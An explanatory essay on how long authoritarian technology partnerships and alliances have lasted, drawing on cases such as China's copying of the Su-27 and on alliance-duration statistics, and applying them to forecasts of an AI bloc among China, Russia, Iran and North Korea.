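# How long authoritarian technology alliances last, and what that implies for forecasts of AI blocs

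## What a technology partnership is and what an AI bloc would share

In a technology partnership, one state gives or sells technology to another, or the two develop it together. Authoritarian states, whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections, have formed many such partnerships, covering aircraft, missiles, computers and nuclear know-how. The Soviet Union helped China set up an aircraft industry in the 1950s and withdrew its advisers in 1960. More recently, Iran has shared drone technology with Russia, which now builds its own versions. Historians and defence analysts have studied what the suppliers in these partnerships shared, what they withheld and how long the partnerships lasted.

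This history bears on several published forecasts and scenarios that predict some form of AI bloc among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An AI bloc is a group of states that pools AI inputs or rules among its members and limits them for outsiders. The four would have to give each other chips, models or know-how that they deny to others, and keep doing so when a member's interests change. Trading with one another and voting together at the United Nations would not be enough. Think tanks disagree about how close the four are even outside AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New, Broader Alliance of Autocracies* describes a growing network of autocracies that has begun to build its own institutions. Chivvis and Keating's *Cooperation Between China, Iran, North Korea, and Russia* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) found the four "far from a coherent bloc" and cooperating almost entirely in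 pairs. The Australian Lowy Institute's *The rise of authoritarian cooperation* (2026) reports more cooperation than before, but describes the grouping as transactional and leaderless and notes that its four leaders have never held a summit together.

The label "authoritarian" covers different kinds of regime. China is a one-party state with a state-led capitalist economy, Iran is a theocracy that holds elections, and North Korea's leadership has passed down one family. The Lowy Institute classifies Iran as "illiberal" because its constitution puts some limits on state power. But voters can't remove Iran's rulers, and by that test it belongs with the other three. Wider lists apply the label more loosely. The Council on Foreign Relations counts at least sixteen more countries in its network, including Turkey, a NATO member, but leaves out Vietnam and Singapore because their economic and strategic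 ties hold them back from joining. Membership therefore depends partly on how countries behave, so it is unsurprising that the members cooperate.

Democracies also join bodies that China leads or helped to found. India belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, and to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil and South Africa. Britain, Germany and Australia joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing even though the United States pressed its allies to stay out. The membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, may well be just as mixed.

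### Alliance, alignment and partnership

An alliance is a treaty that obliges states to help each other in war or crisis. An alignment is cooperation against a common opponent without a treaty duty to fight. (In AI research, "alignment" instead means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.) A technology partnership can exist within an alliance, within an alignment or outside both. In the 1970s, for example, Britain licensed a jet engine to communist China but had no treaty obliging it to defend China.

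Scholars use these terms much more loosely. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, reports more than thirty definitions of "alliance" in the literature and a long list of names for the relationship between China and Russia, from "axis of convenience" and "entente" to "ambivalent embrace". Wilkins (2019), in *Evolving Security Alignments of the Indo-Pacific*, uses "alignment" as a broad term that covers alliances and many other relationships. Wilkins classes the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation as an alignment but not an alliance, because its members cooperate on security through a web of "strategic partnerships" without a mutual defence pact.

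Estimates of how long alliances last depend on what counts as an alliance. Correlates of War's *Formal Alliances (v4.1)*, a standard dataset covering 1816 to 2012, includes defence pacts, neutrality and non-aggression pacts, and ententes, which only oblige the signatories to consult in a crisis. Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, a rival dataset also distributed by QoG, a data archive at the University of Gothenburg, codes a similar range of promises for 1815 to 2018. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) reports that 56% of all alliances contain a pledge of non-aggression and 49% a pledge to consult. States often sign non-aggression pledges because they distrust each other, so a survival rate computed over all these treaties combines agreements between friendly states with agreements between wary ones.

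Chivvis and Keating describe a formal defence commitment in two of the six pairs among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. North Korea's commitment with China is decades old. Its commitment with Russia dates from June 2024 and promises "military and other assistance", a phrase that Chivvis and Keating think Moscow kept vague on purpose. Kim Jong Un promptly spoke of a new ally, but Vladimir Putin has not called the arrangement a formal alliance. China and Russia, the pair at the centre of most talk of a bloc, are aligned but have no formal defence commitment.

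### Four levels of transfer

How much technology a supplier hands over matters as much as whether it signs an agreement. Transfers can be divided into four levels: finished goods, licensed assembly, designs and production equipment, and the ability to design the next generation. Choi (2009), in *Technology Transfer Issues and a New Technology Transfer Model*, lists older models with similar divisions into "material", "design" and "capacity" transfer. The Su-27, a Soviet-designed fighter that China bought, assembled, copied and then reworked, illustrates all four levels. Most details of this case come from Saunders and Wiseman (2011), in *Buy, Build, or Steal*, a study for the US National Defense University.

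China began by buying finished aircraft, receiving twelve Su-27s in 1992 and another twenty-four in 1995 and 1996. Buying is the quickest way to get a modern fighter, and the deal often includes pilot training and help with maintenance. But the buyer learns little about making the aircraft and still depends on the seller for spare parts. Iran had this problem after its 1979 revolution, when the United States stopped supporting the American fighters that the Shah's government had bought.

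Licensed assembly followed in 1996, when Shenyang Aircraft Corporation, a Chinese manufacturer, signed a $2.7 billion agreement to build 200 Su-27s from Russian kits under the name J-11. China could not export the J-11s, and each had to carry a Russian engine, radar and avionics (electronic systems), none of which Russia licensed for production. The first two aircraft were so badly put together that Russian technicians had to rebuild them. Shenyang completed only five in its first three years, but by 2002 it was assembling them to a high standard, and by late 2004 it had delivered 95 from the 105 kits Russia had sent.

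Russia shared only part of the designs. It handed over manufacturing documents in 1997 and accepted that Shenyang would make many replacement parts itself, and the Russian factory put less into the kits as Shenyang's skills grew. Chinese engineers reverse-engineered the restricted systems without permission and built substitutes for them. The result was the J-11B, with roughly 90% Chinese-designed parts and subsystems, according to Chinese industry sources. When Russia found out, it cancelled the kits it still owed.

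*The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) reports that China answered Russia's complaint by arguing that the J-11B was a new aircraft, with better avionics, composite materials and more advanced weapons. China then derived a carrier fighter, the J-15, from a prototype of a related Russian aircraft bought from Ukraine, and apparently reworked the Su-30 into the J-16. Chinese planners call this sequence introduction, digestion, absorption and re-innovation. These redesigns of existing Russian aircraft go only part of the way to designing a new generation. The J-20 stealth fighter, which was in test flights by 2011, comes closer.

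Russia gave China finished goods, licensed assembly and some of the designs, and China developed the rest of its abilities on its own. Judging only by what China can build today would therefore overstate how much Russia shared. Suppliers rarely share design ability on purpose. Saunders and Wiseman give the example of a fifth-generation fighter that Russia and India planned to develop together, with Russia doing 75% of the work. They doubt that Russia would have offered this if its economy had not been in such a poor state around 2000. India left the project in 2018.

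### Why blueprints are not enough

The Chinese engineers who botched the first two J-11s had the kits and the manufacturing documents but lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by working alongside experts and that nobody can fully write down. Jet engines are the clearest example of the problem, and China had already struggled with one, the British Spey.

Under the licence from the 1970s, Rolls-Royce supplied Spey engines and kits to a factory in Xian. According to Cheung and colleagues, Chinese officials believed they could take a few samples apart and copy them, so the production run was tiny. Rolls-Royce sent experts to help, but the Chinese side kept them out of the production halls and came to their hotels with questions. The baffled advisers pointed out that engineers learn to make an engine by making many of them. The attempt failed. China changed its approach in the second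 half of the 1990s and set up a joint factory with Rolls-Royce for engine components, but it did not put its own version of the Spey into serial production until the late 2000s.

Some of China's weakness in aircraft engines dates to 1960, when the break with Moscow cut short the advanced training of large numbers of Chinese engineers in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. China kept the blueprints but could make only modest changes to the engines. As late as 2010, according to an article that Cheung and colleagues cite, the Chinese Academy of Engineering had five specialists in aircraft engines, most of them retired. In 2011 the J-11B still flew with an imported Russian engine, and the Chinese substitute took twice as long to reach the same thrust.

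### Three meanings of "durable"

People who call a technology partnership durable may mean that its treaty stays in force, that goods keep flowing, or that technology transfer deepens. Depending on the meaning, the partnership between Russia and China could be said to have ended in 2006 or never to have ended. Their 2001 treaty of good-neighbourliness remained in force throughout the Su-27 dispute, and Russian engines kept arriving for Chinese fighters. But Saunders and Wiseman found in 2011 that Russia had refused every substantive new agreement on military aviation technology since 2006. The two governments settled the dispute in the early 2010s and resumed negotiating large arms deals.

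The test results differ more sharply for China and North Korea. Their defence commitment has lasted for decades, and trade with China made up nearly all of North Korea's foreign trade in 2023. But China has refused to give North Korea nuclear weapons technology and has backed some of the sanctions on the North's nuclear programme.

A partnership's success at one test can cause it to fail another. Iran sold Russia thousands of drones for the war in Ukraine, and Russia now makes drones itself at a plant in Tatarstan. For this reason, Chivvis and Keating ask how much Russia will rely on Iranian supplies in future. If the orders stop, the partnership will appear to be in decline when measured by shipments, even though Iran will have given Russia more than most suppliers ever give a partner. Anyone who forecasts that an AI bloc will last should therefore say which test they are using. The treaty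 test is probably the least informative for AI, because two states can keep a treaty in force for decades without sharing any code.

### The inputs to AI, and which of them a supplier can cut off

Building and running AI takes physical goods, information and people. A supplier's hold over a partner depends on which of these it has provided.

| Input | What the recipient gets | Can the supplier cut it off later? |
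|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Specialised processors that train and run large models | Yes, but slowly. Delivered chips keep working until they fail or fall behind, and the supplier can refuse replacements and software support |
| Chip-making tools | Machines that make the circuits on a chip | Yes, over months or years, by withholding spare parts and service engineers |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds a copy can run it | No, once the recipient has a copy. Yes, if the recipient only uses the model over a network |
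| Research know-how | Training methods, code and the tacit skill to use them | Only future teaching. The recipient keeps what it has learned |
| Data | Text, images, sensor records and other training material | Only fresh data. Copies stay |
| Engineers | Foreign specialists who work on site | Yes, by calling them home. The people they trained remain |
| Electricity | Power from across a border, or a data centre on a partner's soil | Yes, at once, though a state that generates its own power has little to fear |

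Chips give a supplier the most control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes this to four features: outsiders can detect large collections of chips, sellers can exclude particular buyers, anyone can count chips and measure their performance, and only a few firms make them. Data, algorithms and trained models lack these features because anyone who has them can give others a copy at almost no cost.

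Unlike a Su-27, which ends up grounded without spare parts, a copied AI model runs as well in its fifth year as on its first day. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights, its developer cannot recall it after release and users can get round its built-in safeguards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. A copied model loses value only as newer models overtake it. That can happen quickly, but in November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. A recipient that lost its supplier could therefore download a fairly recent replacement, though it would still need chips to run the model for many users.

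The four levels carry over to AI with some adjustment. Chips and model weights are finished goods. Adapting a partner's model to local uses, on equipment the partner installed, resembles licensed assembly. Training code, datasets and a working chip factory correspond to designs and production equipment. The top level is a team that can train the next frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) without outside help. A recipient of weights can use the model permanently but is almost as far from the top level as before.

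Open weights also make a poor foundation for a bloc, because rivals can download them as easily as partners can. Members could restrict to the bloc their chips, chip-making tools, unpublished weights, private data and the engineers who know how to train the next model.

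## Why governments share or withhold technology: the theory

A government that gives a partner chip-making tools or training code takes a risk that a seller of grain does not. The partner may grow strong enough to want a different relationship, and may then gain by breaking its earlier promises. When a promise is not believed for this reason, political scientists call it a commitment problem. The standard account is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which is about war but also applies well to technology.

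### Gifts that change the bargain

Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, since war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One reason is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength. The commitment problem can cause war even when neither side hides anything.

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's. The rising state would have a 40% chance of winning a war today and a 70% chance from next year on. War would reduce the declining state's total payoff by 2. From next year, the rising state can demand 0.9 of the stake each year, because that is the most its rival would concede rather than fight. Even if the declining state gets everything this year, peace is worth only 1.9 to it in total. It fights now because a 60% chance of a prize worth 10, minus the loss of 2, is worth 4. A permanent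 even split would be worth 5 to each side, more than either could expect from war now, but the rising state cannot commit to keeping it.

In general, the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight on next year's payoffs. Fearon stresses that neither state misreads the other's motives. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked. If that is right, friendly leaders and a shared ideology do not remove the problem, because the change in power causes it.

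In this example power shifts by itself, whereas a supplier of technology causes the shift. Fearon's discussion of territory is closer to the supplier's case. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war with them. Both sides might have preferred a deal on the islands if Stalin could have credibly promised to stop there.

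Fearon adds that this kind of war can happen only if the smallest possible concession shifts the military odds sharply. If the states can trade in small pieces, they can adjust the bargain as they go. A supplier can send jet engines in batches and watch what the recipient does with each. A complete set of designs, or a file of model weights, passes all at once, although the supplier can choose an older aircraft or a weaker model. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible stakes are commitment problems, not a separate cause of war. By this reasoning, a supplier could still share a technology that cannot be divided, in return for later favours, if it could rely on receiving them.

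A declining state that distrusts its rival has to choose between a bad peace and a war, but a supplier that distrusts its partner can refuse to share its technology, which is far less damaging than war. The same logic should therefore produce many more refusals than wars.

### Abandonment and entrapment

A government that refuses to share technology may lose its partner. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described two fears that allies have. An ally may fail to honour its commitment (abandonment), or it may drag its partner into a war over interests that the partner does not share (entrapment). Snyder credits both ideas to Michael Mandelbaum's 1981 book on nuclear weapons. Measures against one fear tend to make the other worse. Firm support reassures an ally, but it may also embolden it and close off the supporter's other options. Holding back restrains the ally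 but gives it a reason to look elsewhere.

Snyder notes that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. Moscow's vague promise of "military and other assistance" to North Korea fits this pattern. So does selling weapons while keeping the designs, since the seller can stop deliveries if the buyer becomes reckless. But a buyer that fears a cut-off has a strong reason to build its own substitutes, as Chinese engineers did for the restricted systems of the Su-27.

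RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have not identified any case of entrapment in which the United States fought for a partner emboldened by its commitment. It did find that American concern for its reputation with allies, or willingness to adopt their interests, contributed to its involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. These cases all concern one unusually powerful democracy, so they are weak evidence about Moscow or Beijing. Weaker partners may also reduce the risk of entrapment themselves. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that junior allies often manage conflict in a crisis by coordinating with their partner, seeking international help and offering the adversary inducements to negotiate.

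### A simple model of sharing

This model is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. A supplier gains B each year a technology partnership lasts. B can be money, but authoritarian governments also trade favours that keep them in power. Good Authority's *What is authoritarian backscratching* (2025) notes that even North Korea relies on China and Russia for food and raw materials. Each year, the partner has a probability q of becoming a rival. If it does, the partnership ends and the supplier suffers a loss L, because its new rival has its technology. The supplier discounts the future at a rate r, so a gain due next year is worth 1/(1 + r) of the same gain today.

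If gains and losses arrive at the end of each year, the expected gains are B/(1 + r) in the first year, B(1 − q)/(1 + r)² in the second, and so on. They add up to B/(r + q). The expected loss, summed the same way, is qL/(r + q). Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if B is greater than qL. With q at 5% and L at 40, B must exceed 2 a year. The discount rate doesn't affect this condition because it shrinks gains and losses in the same proportion.

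The condition helps explain why governments share components more freely than designs. A buyer of finished aircraft soon runs short of spare parts if it turns hostile, as Iran did after 1979, so L is small. Designs remain useful after a break and help the new rival build more. The table applies the condition to the four levels of transfer, using made-up losses.

| What the supplier hands over | Assumed L | Yearly B needed if q = 5% | Yearly B needed if q = 10% |
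|---|---|---|---|
| Finished goods | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Licensed assembly | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Designs and production equipment | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Ability to design the next generation | 100 | 5 | 10 |

On these numbers, a supplier could reasonably sell engines to a partner it hardly trusts and refuse designs to one it trusts fairly well. Russia's conduct in the Su-27 dispute seems to fit this pattern, since it kept delivering engines while new technology deals stopped. This is only weak support for the model, because a firm that wants to keep selling engines will also withhold the designs, even if it has no worries about war.

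The result assumes, among other things, that the supplier's gains arrive evenly over time. If the recipient instead makes a single payment at the start, that payment must exceed qL/(r + q), and the discount rate matters a great deal. With q at 5% and L at 40, the payment must exceed 20 for a patient supplier that discounts at 5%, but only 8 for a desperate one that discounts at 20%. This may be why Russia, when it was poor around 2000, was willing to offer India a share in a new fighter.

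Another assumption is that L stays the same. If the technology loses a fifth of its military value every year, the threshold in the main example falls from 2 to about 0.7 (with r at 5%). AI models age quickly, which should make governments more willing to share old ones. L is also close to zero for anything the partner could get elsewhere, such as an open-weight model, but it could be enormous for the most capable systems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. A government that believed this would be unlikely to give a partner the means to develop superintelligence first.

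The model also treats q as fixed, which is probably its worst simplification. Sharing designs can raise q, because a recipient that no longer needs its supplier has less to lose from a quarrel. This is Fearon's problem again, and if q rises from 5% to 10%, the required B doubles. But refusing to share can also raise q, as the Soviet Union risked when it decided not to send China a sample atomic bomb. The supplier should therefore compare sharing designs with its best alternative. If it could gain 1 a year by selling components, with L at 4 and both q and r at 5%, designs would have to bring in more than 2.8 a year to be the better choice. If selling only components would annoy the partner enough to raise q to 10%, that threshold would fall to 2.4.

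Entrapment lowers B by its expected loss. For example, a 2% yearly chance that the partner starts a war, with a loss of 25 for the supplier, reduces B by 0.5. If some partnerships lapse without hostility, gains and expected losses shrink in proportion, so the condition is still that B exceeds qL. The yearly termination rate (the chance that a partnership still active at the start of a year ends during it) is therefore not the same as q. Partnerships can end often and still be safe for the supplier, provided that former partners rarely become enemies.

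### Do authoritarian governments make believable promises?

If authoritarian governments are bad at keeping promises, q should be high for every pair among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The usual reasons for expecting such governments to break promises are that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a secretive government is preparing to break a deal, that a ruler who answers to nobody can reverse a policy overnight, and that local courts are unlikely to help a foreign firm if a state-owned partner copies its designs.

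*Arms versus Democratic Allies* (DiGiuseppe and Poast, 2016) describes two ways that democracies hold their leaders to commitments. Voters may punish a leader who breaks one, and a defence pact that a legislature has ratified becomes law, which later leaders find hard to undo. DiGiuseppe and Poast reasoned that a state that trusts its ally will spend less on its own forces, and they tested this on defence pacts and military budgets from 1950 to 2001. Only states with democratic allies spent less. This is indirect evidence of trust, and DiGiuseppe and Poast acknowledge that states allied with autocracies may be arming because they face worse threats.

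They also admit that the argument from voters is weak. The public may not care about a minor ally, and leaders can often escape blame by saying that new information changed their minds. Gartzke and Gleditsch doubt that democracies are reliable allies, because elections replace the people who made the promise. A common enemy can also matter more than either side's form of government. Republican France allied with tsarist Russia in the 1890s because both feared Germany.

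Weak courts may even make international commitments more valuable to autocrats, who can't offer investors the same protection at home. In *Cooperative Autocracies*, Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2018) found that bilateral investment treaties, which limit how much a government may take from foreign investors, do more in autocracies than in democracies to keep leaders in office and improve the investment climate. Technology partnerships rarely include commitments as enforceable as these treaties. After Shenyang copied the Su-27, Russia responded by cancelling the kits it still owed.

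Jessica Weeks (2008) made the best-known case that many autocrats can commit themselves credibly. Her argument concerns audience costs, the punishment a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. She argued that party officials and generals can impose these costs, which scholars had attributed only to voters. They can do so if they are able to act together against the leader, if they dislike bluffing, and if foreigners can see that the leader is vulnerable. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. Kim Il Sung faced no comparable constraint in North Korea, where he once purged seventeen of the twenty-six members of the Politburo.

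Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She reasoned that the target of a credible threat should be less likely to respond with force. She sorted the threatening states by regime type, using the political scientist Barbara Geddes's classification of dictatorships, and controlled for relative power, distance, existing alliances and the issue at stake. Targets resisted about 27% of threats from democracies and from one-party regimes, about 37% from military regimes, and 48% from personalist regimes, in which one leader controls the security services and appointments. The pattern held when she left out the Soviet Union, China, North Korea and other states with many disputes.

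Weeks's findings are hard to apply to technology partnerships because they concern threats, not promises. Party elites who would punish a leader for a failed bluff might applaud the same leader for copying a partner's fighter jet. Perry (2021) addresses promises more directly in *Credible Autocracies*, arguing that strong parties and legislatures make policy harder to reverse, so other party-based regimes can expect an agreement to survive. Perry found that pairs of states with strong ruling parties were 44% less likely than mixed pairs to get into a militarised dispute, and pairs with strong legislatures were 54% less likely.

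Still, one-party states do fight each other, as China and Vietnam, both under communist parties, did in 1979. In *Dictatorial Peace?*, Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry (2002) also found that one-party states were more peaceful towards one another than mixed pairs were, but one-party states were the only type of dictatorship to have fought a war against its own type since 1945. Sharing technology takes more than avoiding war. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) studied cooperation directly, and Haggard and Cottiero (2021) cite their work to support the point that authoritarian regimes do act collectively. But governments can act together in regional bodies without trusting each other with engine designs.

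It is unclear what the theory implies for China and Russia. Perry contrasts the Sino-Soviet friendship of 1950, which soured in less than six years, with the present relationship, which had already lasted more than twenty when Perry wrote. The earlier partnership was between two communist one-party states, whereas Russia today has no ruling party like the Soviet one. If one-party rule were the main thing that makes promises believable, the earlier partnership should have lasted longer. In Weeks's data, which end in 1999, post-Soviet Russia and Iran belong to a mixed group whose threats were about as credible as those of democracies. Since then, power in both Russia and China has become more concentrated in one leader, and China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018. A regime can thus become more personalist during a partnership, which would raise q after the supplier has already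 handed over the technology.

### The sizes of B, L and q

None of these theories supplies values for its terms. With L at 40, the required B is 0.8 a year if q is 2% and 4 a year if q is 10%, so small changes in q matter a lot. Governments do not publish their estimates, and the leaders of one government may well disagree about them. An outsider can also explain any decision after the fact by supposing that B was large when the supplier shared and small when it refused, so the model makes no testable prediction until someone measures its terms separately. Fearon's theory has a similar limit. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

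Researchers can roughly estimate q from the history of past partnerships, provided that they separate those that lapsed from those that turned hostile. Archives sometimes record what suppliers thought they stood to lose. Matthew Kroenig's statistical work on which states have helped others towards nuclear weapons is one attempt to infer such calculations from what suppliers did. Of the three numbers, B is probably the hardest to estimate, because it includes things like diplomatic support and a ruler's sense of security, which have no market price.

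## What statistics say about how long alliances last

Nobody has measured q, the yearly chance that a technology partner becomes a rival. The nearest substitute comes from political scientists who have listed nearly every alliance since 1815 and used the lists to estimate how long alliances last, how they end, and whether allies fight for each other. These base rates (how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases) are a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but they describe treaties, which can stay in force long after cooperation has stopped.

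### How alliances end

In *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996), Kurt Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than other alliances, which he took as evidence that democracies keep their commitments better. But an alliance can end early without any member breaking its commitment, for example because the enemy it was aimed at has been defeated, and this weakens the evidence.

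In *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (1997), D. Scott Bennett compared four explanations of how long alliances last: states ally to combine their military strength, states ally to trade protection for influence, states ally to suit domestic politics, and alliances build up organisations and habits that keep them going. He fitted a hazard model to 207 alliances, estimating the risk that an alliance still in force would end in a given period and how that risk changed with conditions. Domestic politics and the trade of protection for influence both mattered. The fourth explanation did badly, because alliances became more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted. This is notable because fragile alliances tend to end first, which by itself would make the risk appear to fall with age.

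*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006; journal version 2007) records how alliances ended as well as when. It covers 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, drawn from the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions dataset. Of these, 105 ended because a member violated or renounced them, and 75 because the members agreed on a new treaty with different obligations. Another 47 ended on schedule, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence, as Poland did in 1939. The remaining 44 were still in force at the end of 2001 or had been replaced by a treaty with the same main promises.

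Alliances that ended on schedule lasted 7.9 years on average, while those that ended in violation lasted 8.8 years. The length of an alliance is therefore poor evidence that its members kept their commitments.

Leeds and Savun then asked what makes leaders end an alliance early, whether by violating it or by renegotiating it. They compared conditions in each year with those in the year of signing. If either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10%, up or down, the risk of an early end was 88% higher. A marked change in either member's political institutions raised the risk by 53%. Bennett, who measured changes within five-year periods, had found no clear link between regime change and termination, possibly because that method misses gradual change since the alliance was signed.

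Leeds and Savun also found that a fall in the outside threat raised the risk by 62%, but the effect lost statistical significance when they changed their cut-off for a fall. A new alliance with an outsider raised the risk by 226%, but they suspect this figure is misleading, since a government that already wants to leave an alliance will look for a new partner first.

Treaty terms also mattered. Alliances that included cooperation on other matters, such as trade, were 62% less likely to end in violation, and alliances between a major and a minor power were 59% less likely. Ratification had no clear effect on violation. Provisions for coordinating forces in peacetime doubled the risk of violation, although Leeds and Savun had expected them to make allies more faithful. They tentatively suggest that ambitious promises may break down in quarrels over how to carry them out. A 1980 alliance between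 Syria and Libya, which was supposed to merge their armed forces completely, failed quickly for this reason.

Joint development of technology also requires constant coordination, so the Syrian and Libyan experience may be relevant. But the statistics can't show whether the clauses caused these outcomes, because friendly governments may be more willing to add trade provisions, and nervous ones may insist on joint planning.

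Authoritarian alliances appear particularly sensitive to who holds power. *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009) describes a study by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel of bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. When a new leader of a non-democracy relied on different supporters from the old one, violation became nearly four times as likely. The same change had no observable effect in democracies. Because the risk comes from the change of supporters, a successor from the same ruling group need not endanger the alliance.

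### From a yearly rate to a forecast

If an alliance's yearly termination rate, p, stays constant, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 5% rate, an alliance has a 95% chance of surviving the first year. Its chance of surviving two years is 95% of 95%, or about 90%. This falls to about 60% for ten years and about 36% for twenty. The same formula converts a forecast into a yearly rate, so someone who gives a partnership a 70% chance of lasting five years is assuming a rate of about 7%.

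Leeds and Savun's data include 180 early endings in 3,878 alliance-years (one alliance in force for one year counts as one alliance-year). That is about 4.6% a year, which implies a 62% chance of avoiding an early end for ten years. The true rate is probably a little lower, because the alliance-years cover only 289 of the 304 alliances. The rate also changes a good deal with the definition of an ending.

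| What counts as an ending | Endings | Yearly rate | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation only | 105 | 2.7% | 76% | 58% |
| Violation, or renegotiation into weaker promises | 144 | 3.7% | 68% | 47% |
| Violation or any renegotiation | 180 | 4.6% | 62% | 39% |
| Any ending, including expiry and conquest | 260 | 6.7% | 50% | 25% |

All four rows come from the same alliances. The second row is probably the most useful for a technology partnership, because partners who renegotiate to promise each other more are still cooperating. The first row is the closest to q, but the match is loose, because allies can break a treaty without becoming enemies. If q were 2.7% and the loss L were 40, as in the earlier example, the supplier would need to gain about 1.1 a year from sharing to make it worthwhile.

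The same data show why the average length of past alliances can mislead. The 260 alliances that ended had lasted roughly ten years on average. Across all the alliances, including those that had not ended, there was one ending for every fifteen alliance-years, which implies an average life of about fifteen years if the rate is constant. The first average is lower because it leaves out the alliances that had not ended, which statisticians call censored cases, and many of those were old. Anyone who estimates the life of technology partnerships only from famous break-ups makes a similar mistake.

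Bennett's finding that risk rises with age complicates forecasts that assume a constant rate. If the yearly rate starts at 3% and rises by half a percentage point each year, the chance of surviving ten years is about 58%, almost the same as with a constant 5%. But the chance of surviving twenty years is only about 20%, instead of 36%. Assuming a constant rate is tolerable for a forecast over five or ten years but becomes less accurate after that.

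The choice of comparison group makes an even larger difference. The think tank Defense Priorities, citing a 2023 book by Brian Blankenship, reports that alliances formed between 1815 and 1944 by states other than the United States lasted under ten years on average, while American alliances since the Second World War have averaged more than forty. If 4.6% of alliances ended early each year, only about 15% would avoid an early end for forty years. Leeds and Savun's sample contains only alliances between two states, so it leaves out NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Almost two-thirds of its alliances joined two non-democracies, which makes it more suitable for studying authoritarian partnerships, though those non-democracies range from nineteenth-century monarchies to communist states.

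### Whether allies fight when war comes

An alliance may last for decades without being tested, so researchers have also counted how often allies kept their promises in wars where an alliance came into play. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compares the main estimates. Alan Sabrosky's 1980 study found that allies honoured 27% of alliances. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) put the figure at 74.5% for the period up to the end of the Second World War.

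Most of the increase came from checking what each treaty promised. Earlier researchers had counted an ally as unreliable if it did not join the war, even if it had promised only neutrality or the treaty did not apply. For example, the American promise in the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a Cold War defence pact, covered only communist aggression, so it did not oblige the United States to defend Pakistan when India and Pakistan fought in 1971.

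Brett Ashley Leeds later studied which allies broke their promises in the wars of 1816 to 1944. According to Kimball and Alatassi's summary of that 2003 study, non-democracies and major powers were more likely to break them, as were states whose power or political system had changed since they signed. Major powers were especially likely to break promises to minor ones. This is hard to reconcile with Leeds and Savun's finding that unequal alliances were less likely to end in violation. Perhaps a strong state gives up little by keeping a weak ally in peacetime but would lose too much by fighting for it.

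Later estimates are lower. When Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003, the rate fell to 50% for all types of alliance and 41% for defence pacts alone. The most recent study, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), uses updated data and alternative definitions, and puts the rate over two centuries at about two-thirds. Reliability was lower after 1945, especially in alliances of more than two states, but a few closely related cases account for the drop in these larger alliances.

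Storm argues that all these numbers probably understate reliability, because an alliance that deters an attack never enters the sample. Also, if aggressors prefer to attack states whose allies seem likely to stay out, the alliances that face war will be weaker than average. Storm also objects to definitions that require an ally to enter the war. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States escorted Taiwan's supply ships and gave it Sidewinder missiles, but did not fight China. A definition that ignores such help is particularly unsuitable for research on technology partnerships, where equipment is often all a partner expects.

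Tests of whether allies keep their commitments in wartime miss most violations. Of the 66 violated alliances in Kimball and Alatassi's data, only 15 broke down during a war. The other 51 ended in peacetime, when a partner decided that the arrangement no longer suited it. A technology partnership is likely to end the same way.

### Are authoritarian states worse allies?

If democracies are more reliable than authoritarian states, general averages will overstate how long an authoritarian AI bloc is likely to last. Leeds and Savun found that democratic members lowered the risk of violation by 55%, which fits Gaubatz's result. The main dissent is Gartzke and Gleditsch's *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They argue that governments sign formal treaties when their word alone is not enough. Democracies gain the most from formal commitments because their informal ones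 are weak, since governments change and organised interests can capture policy on matters that most voters do not follow. Their treaties may therefore last longer without the governments being any more trustworthy. Gartzke and Gleditsch also found that democracies were less reliable at actually intervening in their allies' wars.

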